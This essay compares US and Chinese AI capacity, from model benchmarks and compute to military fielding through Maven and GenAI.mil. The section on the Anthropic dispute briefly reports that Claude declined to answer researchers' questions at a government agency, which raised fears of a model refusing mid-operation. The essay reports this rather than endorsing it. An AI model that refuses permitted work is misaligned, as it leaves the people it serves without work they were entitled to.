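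Each country's share of top AI researchers depends on whether analysts count people by where they studied or where they work. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Many then moved to the United States, where people of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in 2025. Of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Qian takes this as evidence against a general brain drain back to China.

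But where people moved years ago is weak evidence about today's graduates. Stanford University's researchers found that migration of AI talent to the United States had dropped by 89%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). America could keep its existing researchers and still lose its advantage if new ones stopped coming. Headcounts also don't measure how much compute each researcher has for experiments, which Qian gives as one reason Chinese companies struggle to recruit from the United States.

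Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. This comparison leaves out much of the money that Chinese state funds put into technology companies, as well as what large companies spend on their own data centres. According to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), Goldman Sachs projected that the biggest American technology companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related equipment in 2026, and the biggest Chinese ones about $102 billion. On that measure the ratio is only 7.5 to 1.

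Even the smaller ratio far exceeds the American lead in models. Money buys less in the United States, where the leading AI companies pay salaries roughly eight times those at Chinese ones. Chinese developers also get some of what American money buys, through published research or copied models.

### Papers and patents

China accounts for 23.2% of AI publications and 69.7% of AI patents worldwide, according to The Next Web's report on Stanford's figures. Caixin Global (2026) reported that China also has 41% of the top papers. But Stanford counted 50 notable AI models from the United States and 30 from China.

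One reason for the mismatch is that papers and patents cover only what people choose to disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic keep many of their most valuable methods secret, so their best work may never appear in a count of publications. Patents vary enormously in value, and a country can increase its number by rewarding people for filing them. Citations indicate quality better, but they take years to accumulate. The count of notable models depends on somebody's judgement of which ones are notable, and a small improvement counts as much as a breakthrough.

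### The gap between the best models

In April 2026, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concluded that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely". Much of the press coverage relied on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one. In March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, scored 1,464, a difference of 2.7%.

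That percentage has no useful meaning. Arena scores have an arbitrary zero point, so adding 1,000 points to both scores would shrink the percentage without changing how often either model wins. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a model d points ahead should win 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the votes, which is 56% for a 39-point lead. Voters therefore preferred the American model only slightly, but many of their questions may have been too easy to reveal a difference between two strong models.

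Scores on harder tests show a wider gap. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 (Ahmed 2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*). Ahmed cites estimates that Chinese models are up to nine months behind.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index provides a longer record. It uses the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty on a single scale, so that researchers can compare models evaluated on different tests. Epoch AI found that every leading model since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

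A gap in months is easier to understand than one in points, but it depends on how analysts match the models. Companies release models at irregular intervals, and two models rarely get exactly the same score. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three ways to handle this. Suppose the best American model scores 140 in January, its successor scores 150 in July, and a Chinese model scores 145 in December. An analyst who matches the Chinese model to the January model gets a gap of 11 months, and one who matches it to the July model gets five. An analyst who draws a smooth line between the American scores gets eight months, because the line reaches 145 in April.

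The measured gap depends on which models are compared. Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had been only four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but this comparison is between open and closed models, not between countries, and it covers a shorter period.

### Unreleased models

Public benchmarks probably understate the American lead, because they cover only models that outsiders can test. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic published data on three internal models, from August, September and November. The November model was well ahead of Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). OpenAI had disclosed an unreleased model two weeks earlier.

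Epoch AI dates models by their public release. If an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in May, while a Chinese company finishes an equally good one in October and releases it at once, the measured gap is five months but the real gap is nine. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites evidence that Chinese companies tend to release their models quickly, and therefore adds about two months to Epoch AI's seven-month gap. The adjustment is one author's judgement, and a Chinese company could also be keeping a strong model secret.

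Gaming the benchmarks could have a similar effect. A company that trains its model for well-known tests can get a high score without making the model much better at anything else. A company that is behind has more reason to do this, though the leader can do it too.

### How much of China's capacity is its own

Chinese models are closer to American ones than expected given China's compute. IFP estimates that a 16-fold advantage in compute should give a lead of about 13 months. If each doubling adds the same amount of time, it adds about three and a quarter months, and a 9-fold advantage would give a lead of about ten months. So even a disagreement this large about compute changes the expected lead by only about three months.

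IFP estimates that the actual lead is only about 6.5 months, largely because of distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. It estimates that Chinese companies recover about half of the 13 months this way, though the evidence is thin. ChinaTalk thinks the total benefit of following closely behind is larger, because Chinese companies can also buy training data more cheaply a few months later, adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work, and hire people who know those methods. China has rejected American accusations of malicious distillation.

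tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, therefore separate China's homegrown capabilities from those it derives from the United States. A measure of model performance combines the two. That is appropriate for judging what the PLA could use next year, since a copied model works as well as an original. It is misleading for judging whether China could take the lead, because nobody can copy a model that does not exist yet.

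How much China relies on US models may soon change. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic's early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data available to distillers by 90 to 99%, though the company expects people to find ways around them. If the gap between US and Chinese models widens over the next year, that will be some evidence that distillation mattered as much as IFP thinks.

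### When algorithms improve faster than hardware

Anthropic has long treated compute as America's main advantage. Earlier in 2026, it published two scenarios for 2028, and the favourable one depended on the United States defending its compute lead. But in December the company disclosed that it had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the state of the art, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute and that many recent gains had come from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

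Older models already showed that similar performance can come from very different amounts of training compute. Epoch AI estimates that xAI, an American company, used 3.5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 3 in early 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from about the same time, took 4 × 10^24, roughly a ninetieth as many. The two models scored 138.7 and 139.3 on the Capabilities Index, a difference well within the margin of error.

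An algorithmic improvement lets a developer get the same result from fewer operations, so the capacity to develop AI depends on compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a country with a sixteenth of the leader's compute would need algorithms about 19 months ahead of the leader's to match it. The faster algorithms improve, the smaller the lead it would need, and the more a comparison of chips alone can miss. If efficiency improved 36-fold a year, a lead of about nine months would be enough.

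METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and thought AI's help with the research was the most likely cause. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, and progress on messier work may be slower.

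China's shortage of chips still matters. McCandlish stressed that compute is still essential for AI research, because researchers need it to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Parrack adds that a company with more compute can run more AI systems as researchers in parallel. Compute could therefore become a worse guide to how good a particular model is but a better guide to how fast a country's models improve.

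OpenAI proposed a different measure, pretraining loss. Developers first train a language model to predict text, and loss measures how badly it does so. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code, solve scientific problems and act as assistants. The figures he published for OpenAI's models, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, show how much that stage can add.

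| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four models at predicting text but scored 12 points lower than o3. Comparing American and Chinese models by loss could likewise rank a less capable model higher. Kaplan prefers a combination of capability tests, evidence of how much AI is speeding up research, and third-party auditors inside the companies. These auditors could also find out about unreleased models, but no such arrangement covers both countries.

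### Three rankings that disagree

Several institutions each combine such figures into a single ranking. Three of the best-known rankings are Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, the Critical and Emerging Technologies Index from Harvard's Belfer Center, and the Critical Technology Tracker from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra.

| Ranking | What it covers | Weights | Result |
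|---|---|---|---|
| Vibrancy Tool (late 2025) | AI research, economy, infrastructure, policy and other areas | Stanford's defaults, which users can change | United States about 79, China about 37 |
| Belfer index (June 2025) | Five technologies, including AI | Semiconductors 35%, AI 25%, biotechnology 20%, space 15%, quantum 5% | United States 84.3, China 65.6 |
| ASPI tracker (December 2025) | Highly cited research in 74 technologies | None across technologies | China leads in 66, United States in 8 |

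Stanford's tool is the only one of the three that is entirely about AI. Its 2024 edition used 42 indicators in eight groups: research, the economy, infrastructure, education, diversity, public opinion, responsible AI, and policy and governance. Several of these reflect well on a country's AI industry but have little to do with military power. For example, a country can gain points by passing AI laws, whether or not they help anyone build better models.

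The Belfer Center's researchers were more interested in national power. They gave semiconductors the largest weight, which helps the United States and its allies because China still depends on foreign equipment to make advanced chips. They found China much closer to the United States in biotechnology and quantum technology, but these together count for only a quarter of the total. AI also counts for a quarter, so the overall score is a poor measure of AI capacity on its own.

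ASPI calculates each country's share of the most-cited 10% of papers in each technology over five years. This measures influential research, which may lead to useful technology later, but not a country's current ability to make the technology. In ASPI's 2024 update, China had moved ahead in research on the design and manufacture of advanced chips. Yet Heffernan reports a September 2026 estimate by the Center for a New American Security that only 26% of the advanced chips from China's main manufacturer, SMIC, were usable, compared with 90% at Taiwan's TSMC.

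The rankings therefore disagree mostly because they measure different things. China could lead the world in AI research, score less than half as much as America for its AI industry as a whole, and be somewhere in between on strategic technologies. All three results would be correct, but none of them alone would show which country is winning an AI race.

### How weights choose the winner

Suppose country A scores 90 on compute and 50 on deployment, while country B scores 60 and 85. The overall score is a weighted average of the two.

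| Weight on compute / deployment | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| 70% / 30% | 78 | 67.5 |
| 50% / 50% | 70 | 72.5 |
| 30% / 70% | 62 | 77.5 |

A ranks above B if compute makes up more than about 54% of the total weight, and below B if it makes up less, even though the data about both countries are the same. Someone who believes that the most advanced models will decide a war will choose weights that favour A, and someone who thinks that using the models matters more will choose weights that favour B. Each will then get a ranking that appears to confirm what they already believed.

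A country that leads on every component of an index ranks first whatever the weights. The United States, for example, leads in all five technologies in the Belfer index. An easy way to test a ranking is to recalculate it with a range of reasonable weights. If the same country stays first, the result is fairly robust, at least for the components included.

Before applying any weights, analysts have to put dollars, patents and people on a common scale, and the choice of scale can matter as much as the weights. American private investment in AI is 23 times China's. If the United States gets 100 points and China gets points in proportion, China scores 4. An analyst who thinks each extra billion matters less than the last might use a logarithmic scale instead. If $1 million of investment gets zero points and the United States still gets 100, China scores 75.

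An average also assumes that strength in one area makes up for weakness in another, which is doubtful when a country needs both. Plentiful electricity does not help a country without chips to use it, and a capable model is of little use to an army that cannot install it. If the weaker score sets the limit, A has an effective score of 50 and B has 60, so B ranks higher regardless of the weights.

### What a good measure needs

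A measure of AI capacity is useful for judging the military balance only if it predicts how well an armed force can do something it needs to do. General benchmarks include many tasks with little military value and omit important ones, such as recognising a submarine in noisy sonar data. According to Heffernan, the American and British governments tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, on cyber operations and found it significantly weaker than the latest American models. That result is more direct evidence of military capability than a 39-point lead on Arena.

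Models with similar benchmark scores can perform very differently, even on ordinary office work. Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on the Capabilities Index. Neither reached the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

A good measure is also hard to game. Kaplan warned that developers could manipulate pretraining loss once it became the basis for a limit. This illustrates Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Governments and companies have a reason if a ranking brings them prestige, investment or looser regulation. Secret test questions and evidence that is expensive to fake make gaming harder. Huawei would have to spend a great deal to build cooling equipment for chips it did not have,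 whereas anyone can file a weak patent. Rivals may also want to look weaker than they are, which a company can do by not releasing its best model.

AI also develops faster than some measures can track. Stanford based its conclusion that the gap had almost closed on models that were out of date within months. A whole generation of AI methods can appear and be replaced within ASPI's five-year window. Frequent updates make a measure more current but also noisier, since a single release can move the gap by several months. Analysts can account for this noise by publishing the trend alongside the latest figure, as Epoch AI does.

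Finally, a measure should come with a margin of error. Epoch AI gives one for each model's score. In its data from December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0, with a range of 148.8 to 157.2, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3, with a range of 139.8 to 153.2. This overlap alone does not show that the models could be equal, because some errors may affect both scores. In November 2026, Epoch AI changed its method so that it could directly estimate the uncertainty in the difference between two models' scores.

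Composite rankings need margins of error even more, because every component adds its own uncertainty. With weights of 70 and 30, country A leads country B by 10.5 points. If each total could be off by six points, B might actually be ahead. The uncertainty about how many chips China has is much larger than that.

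## Measuring the capacity to field AI

A country can build the best AI models in the world and still have armed forces that hardly use them. In September 2026 the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that getting from the first call for proposals to permission to run a product on military networks "could be 18 months", according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). American models lead Chinese ones by only about seven months. If each military uses its own country's best models, its lead over the other is roughly:

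lead in the field = lead in the laboratory − (own delay − rival's delay)

If the United States and the PLA both take 18 months to field AI, the United States keeps its seven-month lead. If the PLA takes 11 months instead, the two are level, and if it takes six, the PLA is five months ahead. The PLA does not publish how long it takes. The American figure is only one official's estimate for a complete purchase, and updates to software already in use can be much faster.

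### Money and organisation

Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who compares AI to electricity, argues that such delays depend on a military's adoption capacity, which is the money and organisational ability it needs to turn an invention into regular use. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), he writes that innovations spread quickly when the hardware is cheap and companies develop the technology for civilian customers. They spread slowly, he argues, when an armed force has to change what it sees as its main task, or when the change threatens its most senior people, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

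His main example is the aircraft carrier, which the British invented in 1918. The Royal Navy was the world's best at fighting with battleships, and at first it wanted carriers mainly so aircraft could spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, used carriers as mobile airfields and transformed naval warfare. Carrier operations were hard to copy even after everyone understood the idea. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed, and by 2018 the Chinese navy had worked on them for two decades and was only beginning to get good at them.

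If this theory is right, the US military will adopt AI quickly for analysis but slowly for drone swarms. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, saved analysts work without threatening any high-status job. Swarms could make expensive crewed aircraft and their pilots less important. Horowitz thinks resistance to this kind of change is part of why the US military stopped funding the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself.

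Events since 2018 broadly fit this pattern. Maven has spread throughout the US military, while Replicator delivered only hundreds of the thousands of drones it promised. But Replicator's failure had other causes too, such as immature products, so it is only weak evidence of resistance within the armed services.

Adoption capacity is difficult to measure in advance. An analyst can look up a military's budget, but its ability to reorganise usually becomes clear only after it has tried. It would be circular to infer that ability from the outcome and then use it to explain the outcome. Horowitz sees the same danger in theories that explain adoption by how open a military's culture is to new ideas.

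### The role of the civilian economy

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that analysts pay too much attention to a country's ability to invent technology (innovation capacity) and too little to its ability to spread technology through its economy (diffusion capacity). He applied the argument to today's rivalry in Good Authority's podcast *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), drawing on the industrial histories of Britain, Germany, Japan and the United States.

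In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, his testimony to a Senate committee, Ding (2023) divided the indicators in a well-known index of national innovation into two groups and averaged each country's 2020 world rankings.

| Average world ranking (lower is better) | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation capacity | 11.9 | 13.8 |
| Diffusion capacity | 26.9 | 47.2 |

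China ranked almost level with the United States at inventing technology but about 20 places behind at spreading it. More than 85% of American firms used cloud computing in 2018, over twice the share of Chinese firms. Ding counted 159 American universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 29 in China. He concluded that China had a "diffusion deficit", as the Soviet Union had in the 1970s.

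These figures are old, and China has changed quickly. In the same testimony, Ding put Chinese language models years behind foreign ones, but the gap is now months. *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion* (Culbreth, 2026) cites Kyle Chan of Brookings, who thinks China now concentrates on diffusion while the United States pursues breakthroughs. Chan's judgement is about priorities, though, and a government can promote AI in factories for years without getting many of them to use it well.

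Ding also warned the senators that his argument was mainly about economic growth, and that innovation might deserve more weight in judging military power. But he thought diffusion mattered there too, because a military can be the first to field a system and still be slow to spread it to all its units.

*Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) develops the military side of the argument from the history of electricity. In 1914 Germany defeated the Russian army at Tannenberg and took about 100,000 prisoners. One of the two main Russian armies there had only 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines, and the Germans could read Russian marching orders. The Russian military had tried to electrify by paying for research, training scientists and subsidising manufacturers, but Russia had too few electrical engineers and imported essential equipment.

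Russia was also poorer than Britain, which might explain its failure regardless of its electrical industry. To test this, Ding and Dafoe look at submarines, a narrower technology that needed a smaller pool of skills. Russia did much better there. It launched the world's first submarine minelayer, and one class of its submarines sank eight merchant ships in the Baltic in 1916–17, while British submarines sank 15 there during the war. Russia's figure is still well short of Britain's, but the gap was smaller than in electrical equipment.

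Horowitz thought that if military AI stayed close to commercial AI, it would spread quickly and narrow the gaps between armed forces. Ding and Dafoe expect general-purpose technologies to spread slowly and to favour militaries that can draw on a large civilian industry. They suggest AI's full military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. That date assumes AI will follow electricity's timetable, though they mention evidence that newer technologies raise productivity sooner. American planners were already using language models in a war in 2026, but a few early uses are compatible with slow change across whole armed forces.

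The two accounts may apply to different parts of the process. A PLA unit can download an open model in an afternoon, as Horowitz's argument suggests. But the PLA needs thousands of competent engineers to adapt it to sonar, logistics and air defence, and this is where Ding and Dafoe expect an industrial base to matter.

Scharre, who rejects the phrase "AI arms race", calls the military rivalry an "adoption competition". In an interview with 80,000 Hours in October 2025, he said the US military was "charitably" five years behind the frontier in adopting AI, and perhaps ten. A delay that long would cancel out American companies' lead of six to 12 months. His estimate is an impression rather than a measurement, and he gave it before the Pentagon opened its main portal for commercial AI models that December.

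Scharre thinks the two countries' institutions are roughly level. China's leaders can order faster adoption, but officials in an authoritarian system may tell leaders what they want to hear. He worries that the PLA will field unreliable systems because it feels behind, or because Xi has demanded them. Yet the serving and former Chinese officers he talks to are sceptical of AI and want people to keep control of it.

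### From prototype to regular use

To find where a military is delayed or blocked in fielding AI, analysts have to follow systems through each step. Economic rankings and expert impressions don't show where the problems occur.

| Step | What has to happen | Observable measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | A supplier shows that the idea works | Requests and contracts for prototypes | Militaries abandon many prototypes |
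| Testing | Testers try it in realistic conditions and security officials approve it | Pass rates and time to approval | Easy tests produce high pass rates |
| Purchase | The military commits regular funding | Budget lines and deliveries | Equipment can stay in storage |
| Training | Units learn to use it and change their procedures | Trained operators and results of exercises | Finishing a course does not prove skill |
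| Use | Units rely on it in their work | Active users, and performance with and without it | Many users may be doing office work |

Some of these milestones are public. Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* reports that NATO's version of the system reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026, meaning it met the alliance command's requirements and had security approval for classified networks. That is good evidence that the system passed testing, but not of how well officers use it.

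The number of prototypes a country builds can be a poor guide to the number of systems it has in use, because losses at each step multiply. Suppose country A builds 100 prototypes and country B builds 60. In A, 20% pass testing, the military buys half of those, and units learn to use half of what it buys. In B, the three rates are 40%, 60% and 60%. A ends up with 5 systems in use and B with about 9.

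| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 100 | 60 |
| Pass testing | 20 | 24 |
| Bought | 10 | 14.4 |
| In regular use | 5 | 8.6 |

Country B fields between eight and nine systems and Country A fields only five, although A started with many more prototypes. To catch up, A would have to build about 173 prototypes or raise its test pass rate from 20% to about 35%. Raising the pass rate is probably cheaper if good prototypes are failing for bureaucratic reasons.

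But B may have a high pass rate because its tests are lax. If half of B's systems fail in combat and all of A's work, B has about four useful systems and A has five. Scharre worries that the PLA might resemble B in this respect. The example also counts every system equally, whereas one good targeting system may be worth more than a dozen translation tools.

### How widely the Pentagon uses Maven

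The Maven Smart System is the best-documented case of military AI in regular use. It combines data from many sensors on one map, uses AI to mark possible targets, and lets users compare the aircraft or weapons available to strike them. In May 2025 the head of the agency that then ran part of the programme said Maven had more than 20,000 active users, more than twice as many as in January (Vincent, 2025). MeriTalk reported that the number had quadrupled since March 2024.

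CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* estimates the current number of users at roughly 80,000, extrapolating from a claim by the main contractor, Palantir, that the number doubles every six months. The claim is plausible, since the earlier official figures imply doubling about every seven months. But the 20,000 were users of more than 35 pieces of Maven software, and CSIS treats them all as users of the Maven Smart System.

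The Pentagon has also committed regular funding to Maven. On 9 March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that it become a "program of record", a formal acquisition programme with its own place in the budget. Every combatant command was already using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The administration requested $2.3 billion in fiscal 2027 for Maven and a related system that helps commanders coordinate strikes.

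The most impressive results come from a series of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. This would be a far larger gain than any benchmark could show if it held in combat, but officers running an exercise control much of what happens, and the Iraq team had to find real targets. CSIS also credits Maven with a tenfold increase in the number of targets the US military could strike in a day, but its example is the first day of the Iran war, when planners worked from a long-standing list.

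Stanley said the Iran war had also revealed the need for a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of munitions stocks. Maven has already replaced between six and ten older systems, and the Pentagon is working to extend it to supply chains, readiness and budgets. The time the Pentagon takes to close a gap found in wartime would be a better sign of its capacity than the number of users.

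### General AI tools and office work

Many more people use GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial AI models. It grew from 80,000 users at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million by June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). By July it had almost 1.7 million (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In September the Pentagon opened versions of ChatGPT and Grok to its three million staff (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). Later that month an official said that more than two million people had used the portal in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

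Two-thirds of the workforce in a single week is very fast adoption, and it makes Scharre's estimate of five to ten years look too pessimistic for office software, but it is poor evidence about combat. Pentagon officials have boasted of using the portal to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). A soldier who logs in once to shorten an email counts as much as a planner who uses the portal all day. Better measures would be how much time the tools save, how many errors they introduce, and how many units have changed the way they work because of them.

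### Audits and bottlenecks

Auditors can see records that outsiders cannot, and they have less reason than programme managers to report success. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, examined the Pentagon's plan to connect sensors and commanders across all the armed services, a plan in which Maven is now central. According to CSIS, the auditors found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide the work and had not set concrete goals or tracked progress towards them. They also found that the services were duplicating each other's efforts, data rules were too restrictive, and few people knew what others had learned from experiments. Individual projects can therefore advance without anyone knowing whether the armed forces as a whole are getting closer to the goal.

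The Pentagon's inspector general has since published the title of its *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven*, which has one recommendation still open. The findings and the recommendation are classified, so the public can see some information about Maven's users and budget but not the most relevant official judgement of how well the agency integrated it.

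Stanley's description of buying software suggests that the main delay is now in getting approval to test software on military networks and then to operate it. This is still one of the bottlenecks that are "really really hard to get around", whereas new contracting methods have cut the time needed to choose a supplier "from months to single-digit days". If approval takes most of the 18 months, choosing a supplier even faster will hardly help. The Pentagon is trying out AI to speed up approvals, which will help only if the reviews still catch faulty or insecure software.

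### The dispute with Anthropic

A military that depends on one private supplier can lose a working system for reasons unrelated to testing or training. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, and its model Claude provided Maven's language abilities during the war with Iran. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said, "We were single-threaded on one vendor".

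After Anthropic insisted on keeping its limits on military use, Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk under two laws on 3 March 2026, in the first week of the war. This allowed the Pentagon to keep the company's products out of military contracts. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

Courts have since ruled differently on the two orders. On 27 August a federal court in California struck down the first, because the law behind it covers the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system. The law behind the second order covers the same risk from "any person", and on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld that order, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The California judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking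 publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The judges in Washington, who split two to one, accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a model might refuse to cooperate during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government had shown that Claude declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had told officials a possible operation would break its terms of use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals. In October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive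 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case.

The legal outcome matters less for measuring capacity than how quickly the Pentagon can replace a supplier. The evidence on that is mixed. Michael said that he could not simply "turn on a few other models", because connecting one to classified systems takes a lot of work. But an official said the Pentagon had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). The official did not specify whether that version ran on a classified network or could do Claude's work in Maven.

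Google, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to supply models for classified networks. The Pentagon is therefore becoming less dependent on any one company, though not on private companies as a group. The number of approved models for each important task and the days needed to switch between them would be more informative than the total number of contracts.

### What outsiders know about the PLA

Bresnick's study of the PLA's difficulties with military AI is the most detailed public one, but it is now mainly of historical interest. It draws on 130 Chinese articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrates on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of those 59, and engineers or researchers in the defence industry wrote 16. Most of the rest came from civilian universities or gave no affiliation.

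Some of the obstacles also trouble the US military. The Chinese writers doubted that the PLA could protect its networks from cyberattack, keep its communications working in an intense war, or build AI that commanders could trust. Other problems seemed more serious for the PLA. It had trouble collecting, managing and analysing military data, it needed better sensors, and its technical standards and testing were weak. Many writers feared that unreliable AI could kill civilians, hit friendly forces or cause a war to escalate.

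Weak testing would make the PLA's pass rates hard to interpret. A unit might approve many systems quickly and find out only in combat which ones work. The caution in journal articles is also evidence against the common American belief that Chinese commanders will automate without hesitation, although the people who write those articles may not make the decisions.

The study can understate or overstate the PLA's problems. Chinese experts may hide the worst ones because criticism could damage their careers. Bresnick allowed for this by treating recommendations as evidence of weakness, but a writer can recommend better sensors even when the existing ones are good. He also left out obstacles involving personnel and ways of fighting, which matter most in Horowitz's theory. All the articles predate the PLA's adoption of recent language models.

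The newer procurement records show requests for DeepSeek-based tools and many private suppliers. This is some evidence against an older view, cited by Ding and Dafoe, that China's military has weak links to its civilian technology industry. But the records cover only prototyping and purchasing. The PLA publishes no figures like those for Maven or GenAI.mil, so outsiders cannot tell whether a unit that requested a DeepSeek tool uses it every day or stopped after a month.

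The PLA also lacks recent combat experience, having last fought a war in 1979. It can study the wars in Ukraine and Iran, hold exercises and build simulations, but none of these fully replaces experience. Exercises, for example, rarely include problems that their organisers did not think of. The Pentagon learned about the gap in its munitions planning from a real war. American experience is limited too, because no recent opponent, including Iran, could jam satellites or sink ships as China might.

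### Comparing forces in one conflict

Even complete figures on fielding would not show who would win a war, because a system that is valuable in one place may be useless in another. Tank counts would have been misleading in 1940, when Germany had fewer tanks than France and its allies but used them better and defeated France in six weeks. To deal with this problem, analysts use net assessment, in which they compare two sides' forces in a specific conflict and take account of geography, training, supplies, allies and each side's plans. The Pentagon set up an office for net assessment in 1973.

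Net assessment often compares unlike things. In a war over Taiwan, the ratio of American to Chinese submarines would matter less than how well the PLA could find American ones. Suppose it has a 1% chance of detecting a particular submarine on any day. The submarine then has a 74% chance of staying hidden for 30 days (0.99^30). If better sonar software raises the daily chance of detection to 2%, the chance of staying hidden falls to 55%. This improvement would not show up in any national AI ranking, but it could change how long American submarines could safely operate near Taiwan.

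The table gives a short scorecard for such a war.

| Issue | United States | China | What public sources leave blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI models | About seven months ahead | Behind, with strong open models | Secret models on either side |
| Time to bring models into use | Four days to 18 months | Unknown | The PLA's approval process |
| AI for planning and targeting | Maven in every combatant command | Many requests for similar tools | How many PLA units use them |
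| Finding ships and submarines | Quieter submarines | Requests for sonar and ocean software | Detection rates |
| Drones within reach of Taiwan | Main Pacific deliveries still to come | Large industry close by | Numbers, range and autonomy |
| Communications under attack | Heavy reliance on satellites | Own experts had doubts in 2020–22 | How either network would perform |
| Combat experience | Recent, against weaker opponents | None since 1979 | How far exercises make up for it |
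| Missile stocks | Depleted by the Iran war | Large and growing arsenal | Exact inventories |

The United States has the better public record in models, targeting software and experience. China would have the advantage of fighting close to home and to its industry, while American forces would have to cross an ocean with fewer long-range missiles than they had before the Iran war. Adding up the rows would be a mistake because they are not equally important and some depend on others. For example, Maven would be much less useful if the PLA cut the links that bring it data.

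Analysts know a good deal about the AI models that companies sell but very little about how either military's AI systems would work under attack.

More openness would fill only some of these gaps. In the same podcast interview, Scharre said that governments have no good way to learn whose swarming algorithm is better except by fighting. He thinks this could make war more likely, because each side may overestimate its own software.

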